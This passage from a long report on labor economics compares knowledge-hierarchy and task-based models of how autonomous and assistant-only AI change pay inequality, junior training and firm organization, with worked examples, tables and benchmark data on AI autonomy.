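| Autonomous, zAI = 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.644 | 2.000 | 0.713 | 4.7 | 2.20 |

When the AI's knowledge is 0.425, the 90-10 ratio falls by a tenth if the AI can only advise and nearly doubles if it can also do the work. Ide and Talamàs use this result to explain why AI helps novices most in some studies and favors experts in others, since the studies may have looked at AI with different degrees of autonomy. In a November 2025 presentation, they suggested that researchers measure an AI's "action quotient" alongside its intelligence.

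In the last row, advanced autonomous AI raises the top-to-bottom ratio from 4.4 to 4.7 but lowers the 90-10 ratio from 2.85 to 2.20. The person at the 90th percentile is the kind of solver the AI competes with and earns a tenth less than before, while the person at the 10th percentile earns 17 percent more. At the upper end, only about the top 5 percent of people gain, and the 90-10 ratio doesn't capture their gains. In a law firm, this would mean that the pay of ordinary partners and associates moves closer together while a few star partners pull away from both.

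Average pay in every row is higher than without AI, as the model implies, but the gain is sometimes small and unevenly spread. Basic autonomous AI raises average pay by 10 percent, but 61 percent of people earn less.

The numbers depend on the even spread of knowledge and on h, and nobody estimated either from data. The propositions are more general, but they mostly concern people at the ends of the scale, while the 90-10 ratio depends on people some way in from the ends. A forecaster can rely on the model's claim that the most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI and the least knowledgeable prefer assistants, but the claim that an AI of a given quality will lower the 90-10 ratio holds only for a particular spread of knowledge.

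Most real systems lie between the two extremes. Ide and Talamàs give the example of Harvey, a legal AI product that automates much document review and contract analysis but can't argue a case in court. They suggest treating the two versions of the model as bounds, with the actual effect between them depending on the average degree of autonomy. For an AI at 0.425, the bounds on the 90-10 ratio are 2.56 and 5.59, and the ratio without AI falls between them. That range is too wide for a forecast, so a forecaster has to estimate how much of the work the AI does without a person.

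### What happens as the AI improves

The five cases compare different AI systems at a point in time. 杨, 陈 and 姜 (2026), in *当 AI 越来越聪明* ("As AI Gets Smarter and Smarter"), a report from ShanghaiTech University, used Ide and Talamàs's model to trace how inequality changes as one system replaces another. They kept the even spread and the helping cost of 1/2, and raised the AI's knowledge from 0 to 1. In their account, inequality widens as basic AI improves, then narrows once the AI passes the old border between workers and solvers and can advise people well, but it does not return to its level before AI.

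The turning point is right for roles, since more people are solvers than before AI below the border and fewer are above it. The path of inequality is less reliable because the chart showing it is a sketch based on the propositions, as 杨 and colleagues state in its notes. Ide and Talamàs's formulas for autonomous AI give a different path in this example.

| Autonomous AI's knowledge | Top-to-bottom ratio | 90-10 ratio |
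|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.4 | 2.85 |
| 0.2 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.425 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.85 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Inequality jumps when autonomous AI arrives, then falls with every improvement in the AI's knowledge, because the top person always earns 2 while the bottom person's pay rises. By the time the AI's knowledge reaches 0.95, both ratios are below their values before AI. But the difference between the highest and lowest pay is always at least 1.5, compared with 1.22 before AI. By that measure, Ide and Talamàs's summary that autonomous AI increases inequality is true at every level of AI knowledge.

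The first rows look implausible. An agent with knowledge of 0.2 gets stuck on four projects out of five, yet a top expert still earns more by supervising two and a half such agents than by leading a team of people. This result depends on the assumptions that a stuck agent always asks for help and that each request takes the expert no longer than a question from a person. A real AI that fails this often would probably hand in wrong work without asking, and firms wouldn't let it take on projects at all.

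A more realistic path would therefore start with assistants and add autonomy later. Suppose a profession begins with an assistant-only AI with knowledge of 0.425, and the next system has the same knowledge but can work alone. The 90-10 ratio falls from 2.85 to 2.56 with the assistant, then rises to 5.59 with the autonomous system. If the AI's knowledge then improves to 0.85, the ratio falls again to 2.20. Extrapolating from any one of these stages would give a bad forecast. The order in which AI gains knowledge and autonomy also affects pay along the way. If autonomy came only after the assistant had reached 0.85, the ratio would fall to 1.11 and then rise to 2.20, never exceeding its starting value.

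### The trade-off over limiting autonomy

A government worried about pay gaps could require people to do the work and limit AI to advising them. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this rule helps the least knowledgeable people but lowers total output, so they present it as a trade-off between output and equality.

In the example, suppose there is enough computing power to run three agents per person. With an autonomous AI at 0.85, wages average 0.713 and the owners of computing power receive 3 × 0.85, or 2.55, per person, so total output is 3.26. If the AI can only advise, output falls to 0.871 and the owners receive nothing. Workers receive all of that output, so their average pay is 22 percent higher than with an autonomous AI.

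| AI's knowledge | Rule | Average pay | Income from computing power, per person | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.425 | AI may work alone | 0.760 | 1.275 | 2.04 |
| 0.425 | AI may only advise | 0.696 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | AI may work alone | 0.713 | 2.55 | 3.26 |
| 0.85 | AI may only advise | 0.871 | 0 | 0.87 |

The size of the output loss depends entirely on the invented figure of three agents per person, but the split between wages and capital income doesn't. With an advanced AI, limiting autonomy raises average pay and reduces the gaps between workers, while the owners of computing power lose more than the total fall in output. With a basic AI, the limit lowers average pay because the best solvers lose the agents they would have supervised.

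The model leaves out who owns the computing power, and ownership may matter more than whether AI is allowed to work autonomously. In the first row, if everyone owned an equal share of the computing power, each person would receive 1.275 in rent. The least knowledgeable worker would then have 1.54 in total, compared with 0.357 before AI and 0.425 with an AI that may only advise. Taxes and transfers could therefore in principle make everybody better off with autonomous AI than with a ban on it. The case for limiting autonomy is strongest if ownership is concentrated and governments can't or won't redistribute.

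A single country may not be able to make this choice. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025) extends the model to two regions and finds that banning autonomous AI only in the emerging economy does little for its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people. Firms elsewhere can presumably still use AI agents for the routine work those workers would otherwise have sold abroad, while the emerging economy's experts lose the chance to supervise AI.

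The type of AI also changes what each region sells. IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) explains that basic AI could move people in emerging economies from routine service jobs into problem-solving, which might reverse the current pattern of trade. Advanced AI would instead add to the supply of problem-solvers in rich countries, where most of the data centers are, and raise demand for routine work from abroad. Pay at an outsourced document-review center could therefore rise or fall because of an AI system that the center doesn't use.

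In a May 2025 presentation of the same work, Ide and Talamàs concluded that only countries that host the computing power can meaningfully regulate AI's autonomy, and that a worldwide limit on that autonomy would lower both inequality and output.

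## Where hierarchy models are weak

The trade-off over limiting AI's autonomy comes from a model that assumes that a single number describes what a person knows, that this number never changes, that firms compete freely for people, and that clients never run out of work. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the pay forecast, and some of the changes reverse it. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below again spread knowledge evenly and set the helping cost at 1/2.

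### When people and AI know different things

Hierarchy models rank knowledge on a single scale, so they can't describe an AI that knows more case law than any law partner but still misjudges what a client will accept.

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models knowledge as having two dimensions. Solving a problem takes enough knowledge in both, and the AI knows more than people in one and less in the other. Nobody can tell in advance who could solve a given problem, so the AI tries first and passes the problems it fails to solve to a person. Each of these takes as much of her time as a new project would. AI agents are plentiful, so renting one costs what it would earn working alone. Her pay then equals the probability that she solves a problem, given that the AI could not.

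Suppose a lawyer and an AI face 100 legal problems that require knowledge of both case law, which the AI knows better, and the client's business, which the lawyer knows better. Either could solve 10 of them alone, only the AI could solve 30, only the lawyer could solve 20, and neither could solve 40. Ide and Talamàs use these shares in a proof. Working alone, the lawyer solves 30 and earns 0.30 per problem. If the AI goes first, she receives the 60 problems it failed to solve and solves 20 of them, so she earns 0.33 per problem.

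The table shows what happens to her pay as the AI improves.

| What the AI learns to solve | Problems it passes on | Problems she solves | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |
| More case law: 10 that neither could solve | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| More about clients: 5 of hers and 20 that neither could solve | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |
| More about clients: 5 of hers and 5 that neither could solve | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |

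In the third row, the AI handles a quarter of the problems that used to need her, but her pay rises by 29 percent because the AI also stops sending her 20 problems that she could not have solved. In the fourth row, it takes the same work from her but removes fewer of the problems she cannot solve, and her pay falls to what she would earn alone.

The result in the third row also requires that the lawyer can't build on the AI's partial answers. If she can, and together they solve 25 of the 40 problems that neither can solve alone, her pay starts at 45/60, or 0.75. The improvement in the third row then lowers it to 20/35, or 0.57, because she had been useful on all 25 problems that the AI learned. Her pay falls whenever she and the AI can jointly solve more than about a third of those 40 problems. Ide and Talamàs support the case of weak cooperation by citing the mathematician Terence Tao, who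 remarked in March 2026 that AI tools had been bad at producing partial progress. This may no longer be true of newer systems.

*The Turing Valley* assumes that everyone has the same knowledge, so it predicts the level of pay but not pay gaps. But its formula can be applied to two lawyers who each solve 30 problems alone and earn the same before AI. The first can solve 25 of the 60 problems that the AI fails on, and the second only 10. With AI, the first earns 0.42 from solving the AI's failures. The second would earn only 0.17 that way, so she keeps working alone for 0.30. The gap comes entirely from how much each lawyer's knowledge overlaps with the AI's, much as in Freund and Mann's task-based model, so a forecaster who ranks people on one scale of knowledge would miss it.

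### If AI does the junior work, who learns?

The basic model also treats each person's knowledge as fixed, which is reasonable for a forecast over two or three years. Over a career, though, most professionals learn on the job from someone more skilled, and in exchange they do routine work for low pay.

In 2025, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo extended their 2017 theory of apprenticeship to study when AI makes this exchange unworkable for a single expert and a single novice. In an invented example, an associate's work is worth $150,000 a year to a firm, and teaching her uses $50,000 of a partner's time, so the firm can pay her up to $100,000. If AI cuts the value of her work to $75,000, the firm can pay only $25,000. Three years of training might raise her later income by far more than she gives up, but she can't live on $25,000, and no bank will accept her future know-how as collateral, so the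 training doesn't happen even though both sides would gain from it.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy in which people are novices first and experts later, and each novice ends up as skilled as the expert she worked for. Novices therefore accept lower pay to work for better experts. Pay can't go below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide likens this to top professional firms, where juniors compete for scarce positions and work very long hours for their pay.

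Suppose six experts have skills of 100, 80, 50, 40, 30 and 20, and each needs three novices to run a project. There are six novices, so the two best experts take three each. Novices acquire the skill of the expert they work for, so the next generation's average skill is 90. If AI then takes over some routine work and a project needs only two novices, the third expert can also hire, which raises output immediately. But two novices now learn from an expert with a skill of 50, and the next generation's average falls to 77. All six novices still have jobs, so the decline would not appear in employment figures.

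The damage can be avoided if AI also saves so much supervision time that the best expert can run two projects at once. She then trains four novices, the second expert trains two, and the average rises to 93. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI is closer to the first case, though he has little direct evidence on which juniors now work for whom.

Ide's argument makes the pay losses from basic AI look worse. In the previous section's example, an autonomous AI with knowledge of 0.425 left the least knowledgeable worker with a solver with knowledge of 0.533 instead of 0.764. If she also learns from that solver, her later pay is lower too. Low starting salaries are partly a fee for training, so a wider gap between junior and senior pay need not mean lower lifetime earnings for people who are hired. The concern is for those who get a worse teacher or none.

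*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models how many juniors firms hire. In the model, firms have a fixed number of tasks, seniors complete more of them than juniors do, and some juniors qualify as seniors each year. Competition keeps the ratio of senior to junior pay equal to the ratio of their productivity.

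In a hypothetical profession, 100 seniors each do two tasks a year and 200 juniors each do one. Each year 8 percent of seniors and 20 percent of juniors leave, and 5 percent of the remaining juniors become seniors, which keeps the number of seniors steady. AI then makes everyone 50 percent more productive. The seniors can now do 300 of the 400 tasks, so firms need only 67 juniors. Firms employ about 100 juniors four years later and 133 in the long run, alongside 67 seniors. The profession returns to two juniors per senior, but people who tried to enter in the first years found two-thirds of the junior jobs gone. A senior earns exactly twice as much as a junior throughout, so this loss of junior jobs would not show up in pay data.

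Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter during such a freeze a "lost cohort". If the shock is large enough, the freeze later causes a shortage of seniors and a hiring boom, and firms alternate between freezes and booms before hiring settles. The next cohort benefits from the shortage.

Only faster learning changes the firm's long-run ratio of juniors to seniors. If AI raised the share of juniors who qualify each year from 5 to 20 percent, the profession in the example would need one junior for every two seniors. It is still unclear whether AI speeds up learning. Friebel and colleagues cite evidence that AI help lets workers perform like more experienced ones sooner, but also that students with unrestricted access to AI did worse in exams once they lost it.

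These papers address the objection that hierarchy models ignore training, but none of them can replace the basic model. Ide assumes that all novices start out identical, and Friebel and colleagues assume only two levels of skill. A forecaster can use these papers to decide whether a short-run forecast will hold for the next generation, but needs another method to work out the full spread of pay.

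### The price of an agent

Much of the difference between the forecasts for autonomous and assistant-only AI comes from price. Autonomous AI has a price in the model, but an assistant is free because its computing power has no other use.

A ban on autonomous AI in a single profession would probably do much less for juniors than the model's economy-wide ban. If regulators allow AI only to advise lawyers, but the same computing power can write software unsupervised, law firms have to pay what software companies would pay for it. Suppose the AI's knowledge is 0.85 and demand from other industries keeps its price at 0.85. The least knowledgeable legal worker uses half an agent's time and earns 0.425 after paying for it, compared with 0.85 if the advice were free.

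Ide and Talamàs can reply that their results still hold when the price of advice is slightly above zero. An answer from an AI system costs far less than an hour of a lawyer's time, so assuming free advice may be close enough for simple questions. The assumption is less accurate for an assistant that works through thousands of documents.

Who gains from AI in these models depends on the assumption that computing power is plentiful. Ide and Talamàs justify it by citing two centuries of exponential growth in computing and AI systems that produce output 10 to 100 times faster than people do. If agents were scarce, firms would bid up their price. With a basic AI at 0.425, the most knowledgeable person earns 2 by supervising 3.5 agents at 0.425 each. At a price of 0.546, she would earn 1.578, the same as before AI. A 29 percent increase in the price of an agent would therefore shift the largest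 gain in the model from her to the owners of computing power. The same would happen in *The Turing Valley*, where the lawyer in the example would stay at 0.30 and the owners would collect the difference.

### How much work clients order

The basic model assumes a very large increase in demand for knowledge work. With an AI at a knowledge level of 0.85 and three agents per person, the number of projects rises from 0.76 per person before AI to about 3.7, so clients would have to order almost five times as many contracts, audits or reports.

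Ide and Talamàs extend their model to the case where there are too few projects to use all the available computing power. Only people who know more than the AI then keep their jobs, and they handle the problems it can't solve. Garicano also distinguishes this case from one where computing power is scarce, and argues that once computing power is free, the key choice is whether the AI is autonomous. In his account, an autonomous AI then pushes people out of work, while an AI assistant narrows pay gaps without taking jobs because a person still has to do the project.

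The table applies this to the running example. In the rows with scarce projects, there are still enough projects to keep every remaining expert busy, which takes two per person when the AI's knowledge is 0.85. An AI agent could finish 85 percent of projects alone, so an expert earns only what she adds beyond that.

| Case | Pay at z = 0 | Pay at z = 0.9 | Pay at z = 1 | Who has work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
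| No AI | 0.357 | 1.139 | 1.578 | Everyone |
| AI at 0.85, plentiful projects | 0.425 | 1.026 | 2.000 | Everyone |
| AI at 0.85, scarce projects | 0 | 0.667 | 2.000 | Top 15 percent |
| AI at 1, plentiful projects | 0.500 | 0.950 | 1.000 | Everyone |
| AI at 1, scarce projects | 0 | 0 | 0 | No one |

In the third row, the 90-10 ratio among people who still have work is 9, compared with 2.2 when projects are plentiful. Whoever controls the projects, perhaps the clients, collects most of the output.

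Even the most knowledgeable person gains from an AI at 0.85 only if the volume of work roughly doubles. If clients ordered only the 0.76 projects per person that they ordered before AI, a few experts could supervise all the work. Their time would no longer be scarce, and the best of them would earn about 0.77, half of what she earned before. Whether AI will raise top lawyers' pay therefore depends partly on how many more contracts clients will want, which the hierarchy model doesn't predict.

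### AI that solves everything

The fourth row of the table shows the other case in which the top loses, where AI can solve every problem and projects stay plentiful. About the top fifth of people are worse off than before AI and everyone else is better off, because excellent advice is available to all. The top-to-bottom ratio falls to 2.

In the model, the best person still earns 2 when the AI's knowledge is 0.99, and her pay drops abruptly after that. At 0.99 she supervises 200 agents and earns 0.01 on each, which is hard to picture in a real office. The drop is abrupt because the model assumes that an agent takes none of her time unless it asks for help.

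Suppose instead that each agent also takes 1 percent of her time, about five minutes of an eight-hour day, to check for undetected errors. She then earns 1.76 with an AI at 0.85 and 1.43 with an AI at 0.95. Once the AI's knowledge passes about 0.925, she is worse off than she was without it. A few minutes of daily oversight per agent are therefore enough to overturn the proposition's forecast that top experts always gain as long as they know something the AI doesn't.

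### Firms that don't compete for workers

In the model, firms make no profit, and anyone whose work becomes more valuable gets a raise. If employers have some power to set wages, they can keep part of the gain.

The assumption that employers compete for workers matters most for the forecast that assistants equalize pay. With an assistant at 0.85, the least knowledgeable worker's output rises to 0.85, and competition raises her pay from 0.357 to 0.85. If she and her employer split the gain equally, her pay rises only to 0.60. If she has no other offers, she may get none of the gain.

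The best defense of the assumption that employers can't hold down pay is that a worker could leave and use the assistant on her own, since in the model advice is free and a firm adds nothing else. This works for a freelance translator, but much less well for a junior lawyer, who needs a license, insurance and clients who trust her. Employers' power to hold down pay changes the 90-10 ratio only if it lowers some workers' pay by a larger percentage than others'. A uniform cut of 20 percent leaves the ratio unchanged. But law partners own their firms, so this power probably lowers associates' pay and widens the gap.

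### Nobody observes h or zAI

A forecaster needs to know the helping cost and the AI's knowledge to get percentages from the model, but no statistic measures either. The number of juniors per senior doesn't determine the helping cost, because it also depends on how much the juniors know. For example, a partner could have four associates because the helping cost is 1/2 and the associates solve half of their problems, or because the helping cost is 1/4 and they solve none.

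The predicted gains and losses depend on the helping cost. With an autonomous AI at 0.85, the least knowledgeable worker gains 19 percent if the helping cost is 1/2 and loses about 0.5 percent if it is 1/4. The most knowledgeable person gains 27 percent at a helping cost of 1/2 and 120 percent at 1/4.

If AI is strong in some areas and weak in others, there may be no single measure of its knowledge. In *The Turing Valley*, however, Ide and Talamàs link pay to success rates that researchers can measure. Many experiments compare how often AI succeeds alone with how often a person and AI succeed together, and treat the difference as the person's contribution. Ide and Talamàs show that when AI tries first, the person's pay equals this difference divided by the AI's failure rate. In the legal example, when the AI learns more about clients, the difference shrinks from 20 to 15 problems, but pay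 rises from 0.33 to 0.43.

They apply this to an experiment by Merali (2025), in which more than five hundred professionals each worked with one of thirteen AI models. Larger models performed better alone, but the performance of people working with them rose much less, so the gap between the two narrowed. This alone does not show that the professionals' work was losing value.

Ide and Talamàs leave measuring the trade-off between output and inequality to future work. For now, a forecaster can use their model to work out who does better under which kind of AI, but has to guess the numbers that determine how much better.

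## Where the two forecasts differ and what would tell them apart

In both models, an AI system that drafts contracts without help widens the pay gap between juniors and seniors, so a forecaster who sees that gap widen learns little about which model is right. To tell the models apart, the forecaster needs to look at outcomes they predict differently, many of which aren't about pay.

### The same AI in both models

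The table applies the same AI, as nearly as each model allows, to the two-lawyer example and the hierarchy example from earlier sections. The task-based figures are senior pay divided by junior pay, and the hierarchy figures are 90-10 ratios, so only the directions of change are comparable.

| What the AI does | Task-based example | Hierarchy example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.24 | 2.85 |
| Takes over drafting (basic autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425) | 4.0 | 5.59 |
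| Makes judgment easier (assistant-only AI, knowledge 0.85) | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Takes over judgment (advanced autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85) | 1.25 | 2.20 |

Althoff and Reichardt, who take the task-based approach, describe simplification and assistant-only AI as similar in spirit, because both let less skilled people solve hard problems and so raise their relative wages.

Senior workers lose for different reasons in the two models. In a task-based model, simplifying legal tasks doesn't directly affect a partner who already meets every skill requirement. She loses only if more people can now do the job and the price of legal work falls. In the hierarchy model, the AI assistant answers questions that associates used to bring to her, so she loses part of her own work even if clients pay the same fees. If partners' advisory hours fell while fees held steady, that would be evidence for the hierarchy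 model.

In the last row, the 90-10 ratio falls in both examples, but they disagree about top pay. When AI takes over judgment in the task-based example, the senior keeps only a small lead in drafting, which can't sustain top pay. In the hierarchy example, the best person's pay rises from 1.58 to 2 because she handles the problems that the AI can't solve. A task modeler could get a similar result by splitting judgment into ordinary and rare cases and automating only the ordinary ones, so part of the disagreement depends on how finely the forecaster divides up the work.

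### What only the hierarchy model predicts

The most distinctive prediction of knowledge-hierarchy models is that basic autonomous AI lowers the output of people who never use AI, because the best solvers leave to supervise AI agents. A task-based model doesn't imply any change in their output, because their own tasks stay the same.

Testing this requires following the same people over time, because if a firm promotes its better associates, the average output of the remaining ones falls even if the help they get is just as good. Partners might also neglect their associates for a few months while they learn a new tool, so a lasting drop in associates' output is better evidence than a brief one.

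The hierarchy model also predicts that basic AI widens the span of control for middling solvers and narrows it for the best, counting AI agents as team members. Personnel files list only people, so a top solver who replaced all her human workers with AI agents would be recorded as having no team.

A wider average span is weak evidence by itself for help between colleagues. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that gives each task to whichever person or AI agent costs least after allowing for the risk of errors. Their model doesn't include passing hard questions upward, but it also produces flatter firms, provided that removing a layer of managers doesn't raise costs. A firm with 64 front-line positions and three layers of managers has an average span of four. Removing one layer while keeping the 64 positions raises the average to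 eight. Better evidence for help between colleagues would be larger teams for middling seniors and smaller ones for the best.

Moves between roles can fit both models. The hierarchy model predicts that basic AI turns some juniors into advisers, and Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which corporate lawyers reported that juniors did more client work and legal analysis once AI reviewed documents. But a task-based model predicts much the same, since an associate who no longer reviews documents spends more time on the remaining tasks. To tell the models apart, we would need to know whether these juniors now answer other people's questions, and whether their pay falls when they start, as it does for some new solvers in the hierarchy example.

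Finally, the forecasts differ in how pay changes would vary with people's rank before AI. In the hierarchy model, autonomous AI hurts people near its own level, so pay changes would dip around that rank, and the dip would move up the ranks as AI improved. In task-based models with several skills, such as Freund and Mann's, pay changes would instead vary widely among people of the same rank, depending on who was good at the automated task.

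### What only the task-based model predicts

In a task-based model, the effect of AI depends on the mix of tasks. Two accounting firms that do the same work and adopt the same system should see the same effect, even if one has ten juniors per partner and the other has two. In the hierarchy model, these firms probably differ in the helping cost or in how much their juniors know, and the predicted gains and losses depend on both.

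If the two firms hire from the same pool of people, competition would push pay for the same person towards the same level at both, whichever model is right. The researcher therefore has to compare output, hiring or team size instead of pay, or else compare firms in separate labor markets, such as different countries. Firms also do not choose their structure at random. One with many partners may take harder cases, so the researcher has to check that the two firms' tasks are alike.

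| What to observe | Hierarchy model | Task-based model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of workers who don't use AI in a firm that does | Falls with basic autonomous AI | Doesn't change | Output of the same people before and after, with records of who used AI |
| Who answers juniors' questions | Less expert people with basic autonomous AI; often the AI if it is advanced or assistant-only | No prediction | Messages, reviews and time sheets that show who helped whom |
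| Team size per senior, counting AI agents | With basic AI, shrinks for the best seniors and grows for others; with advanced AI, grows for all who remain seniors | No prediction | Reporting lines and the number of agents each senior runs |
| Moves between roles | Into advising with basic AI, sometimes for less pay; out of advising with advanced AI | Towards jobs with similar tasks | Job histories with pay and duties |
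| Pay changes by rank before AI | A dip near the AI's level that moves up as AI improves | A scatter at each rank that depends on individual strengths | Several years of individual pay, with measures of skill |
| Firms with the same tasks and AI but different structures | Different effects | The same effects | Task mix, AI use and juniors per senior before AI, from separate labor markets |

The first and last rows are probably the most useful, because the models make opposite predictions there. In rows where the task-based model makes no prediction, an observed change would show that the model leaves something out, but its pay forecast could still be about right.

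### When organization changes the wage forecast

A model with firms can give the same wages as a model without them. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) prove that this happens when firms assign people and machines to tasks in the best possible way and have constant returns, meaning that doubling a firm's staff and machines exactly doubles its output. The economy then has the same output and task assignments as a task-based model, and the same wages once machines do some of the work.

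Firm boundaries don't matter under these conditions. Merging two firms can't reduce output, because everyone can keep doing the same tasks, and splitting a firm into smaller copies of itself doesn't reduce it either.

Both models can have constant returns, since two identical teams in a hierarchy also produce exactly twice as much as one. The models differ in how they combine work into output. In the task-based version, output depends only on the total amount of each task done. In the hierarchy, a worker's output depends on which solver answers her questions.

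Imas and colleagues add organization in a simpler way. Each person or AI agent has task skills, which set output per worker, and a coordination score, which determines how well a firm works as it grows. Suppose AI is twice as productive as people at every task, one AI copy costs 1, and a person could earn 0.6 elsewhere. On task skills alone, a firm would pay a person at most 0.5, so nobody would work there. But if people score 0.95 on coordination and AI scores 0.80, the paper's formula raises the most a firm would pay to about 0.64, and people keep their jobs. They lose them if AI's coordination score rises to about 0.88, even if its task skills stay the same.

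### Coders, writers and coordinators

The paper's main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 at both but have a coordination score of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for coders and writers. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, so a low score in either pulls it down sharply. A team of six coders has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5.

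A coder earns 1.49 if there are only coders and 4.13 once writers join, although her skills haven't changed. A task-based model would also predict a gain, since coding is worth more when someone else does the writing.

The coordinators' pay is harder to explain from tasks. Adding a coordinator to a team of three coders and three writers raises the team's output from 82.7 to 91.0. Output sells for 0.3 a unit, so she adds about 2.5 in revenue. She earns 2.41, and a specialist earns 4.15. A forecast based only on coding and writing would value her work at a ninth of a specialist's, but she earns 58 percent as much.

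Imas and colleagues then add AI systems with different strengths.

| AI in the example | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | Specialist-to-coordinator ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| Matches the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2.2 |
| Beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than the average person | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Average at both tasks but coordinates better than anyone | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.7 |

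The pay gap between specialists and coordinators widens, reverses or returns to about where it began, depending on what AI is good at. In the last case, about half of the coordinators have no work, and they could earn 0.25 elsewhere. The model measures pay relative to the cost of running one AI copy, so the ratios mean more than the levels. When AI is better than everyone at both tasks, specialists' pay falls by 91 percent, but the price of what firms sell also falls by about 90 percent.

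Better AI coordination can also cause sudden job losses that scores of AI's task skills would not predict. In a variant where people could earn 1 elsewhere, AI's task skills stay fixed at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85. At that point, firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms of people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

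### Technology effects and reorganization effects

Imas and colleagues split the change in a person's pay into two parts. The technology effect is the change that would follow from better AI if her firm kept the same people and the same number of AI agents. The reorganization effect comes from changes in the firm's size, its share of AI agents and its mix of human skills.

In one of their simulations, AI gets better at both tasks and coordination. If firms couldn't reorganize, human coordinators' pay would fall throughout. When firms can reorganize, they grow, and good coordination is worth more in a large firm, so coordinators' pay rises before it falls. A forecast that held organization fixed, as Althoff and Reichardt's does, would wrongly predict an early fall in pay. The parameters are invented, so the simulation shows that reorganization can reverse the early change in pay, but not that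 it commonly does.

In the hierarchy example, the least knowledgeable worker loses a quarter of her pay because of a basic autonomous AI that neither she nor her solver uses, so her whole loss comes from reorganization. When AI takes over an associate's drafting and the firm changes nothing else, the change in the associate's pay is a technology effect, which the task-based model is built to measure.

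Measuring the two parts takes data that few researchers have. Imas and colleagues recommend panels that link employers and employees and track how people with different skills move between firms. They also recommend recording companies' AI spending alongside their payrolls, because headcount alone doesn't include AI agents. With both, researchers could compare pay changes at firms that only adopted AI to those at firms that also reorganized their teams. The comparison would still be imperfect, since firms that reorganize probably expect to gain more from AI.

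### How autonomous AI is now

Before testing any of these predictions, a forecaster has to determine which kind of AI firms are using. For basic AI, the knowledge-hierarchy model can predict either a rise or a fall in wage inequality, depending on whether the AI can do work on its own, so measures of autonomy matter more than scores on exam-style tests.

The most direct measure is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, created in 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. According to Scale Labs, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. The team kept 240 of 550 projects and scores AI on 230 of them. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000, in fields such as software, architecture, data analysis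 and animation. The average project therefore took a person about 25 hours and paid a little under $600.

On the Remote Labor Index, an AI system passes a project when its work is at least as good as the professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects (*Remote Labor Index*). By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 16.1 percent (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). In November 2026, its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 41.3 percent (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

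The score depends on the tools as well as the model. In the mid-2026 tests, each project got up to 24 hours of computing time and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticized the work so the first could revise it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A firm that gives its staff only a chat window won't get the same results. Firms may also use a weaker model. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 21.3 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent.

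In October 2025, the assistant-only case clearly described AI in this kind of work better, since agents finished one project in forty. Now that they finish two in five, the autonomous case is a serious possibility. If the score measures knowledge on the hierarchy's scale, this would be basic autonomous AI, because 0.41 is well below the 0.764 that separates workers from solvers in the example. But the real border depends on how many of the same projects junior staff could finish alone, which the index doesn't test. Giving the projects to a few dozen junior staff would settle where the border is fairly cheaply.

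The score also doesn't show whether an agent that gets stuck asks for help, as the hierarchy model assumes, or hands in bad work. With an AI at 0.41 and a helping cost of 1/2, the best person earns 2 by supervising agents that ask. If she also has to check every project, she earns less than the 1.58 she made with a human team before AI when each check takes more than about 8 percent of the time a person would need to do the work. For the index's average project, 8 percent is about two hours.

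The index leaves out much of what senior professionals do. Its designers excluded projects with direct client contact and used only 23 of Upwork's 64 fields. The work also costs about $23 an hour, which is low by the standards of consulting or law. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession's work. If 40 percent of a firm's projects were as self-contained as these, and AI passed on 41 percent of those and none of the rest, it would complete about a sixth of the firm's projects alone and serve as an assistant on most of the others.

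Coordination has to be measured separately. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by roughly 40 to 60 percent, well short of the point where ever-larger teams of agents would outcompete firms of people. The estimates leave out the time saved by working in parallel, so they probably understate what a team of agents is worth to a firm.

Because AI's autonomy rose so quickly, the date of a study's data affects which forecast it can test. Data that end in 2025 mostly describe AI assistants. Narrowing pay gaps in such data would fit both the assistant-only and the simplification forecasts, and would provide almost no evidence about how autonomous AI affects pay.

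## Evidence on output: which workers AI makes more productive

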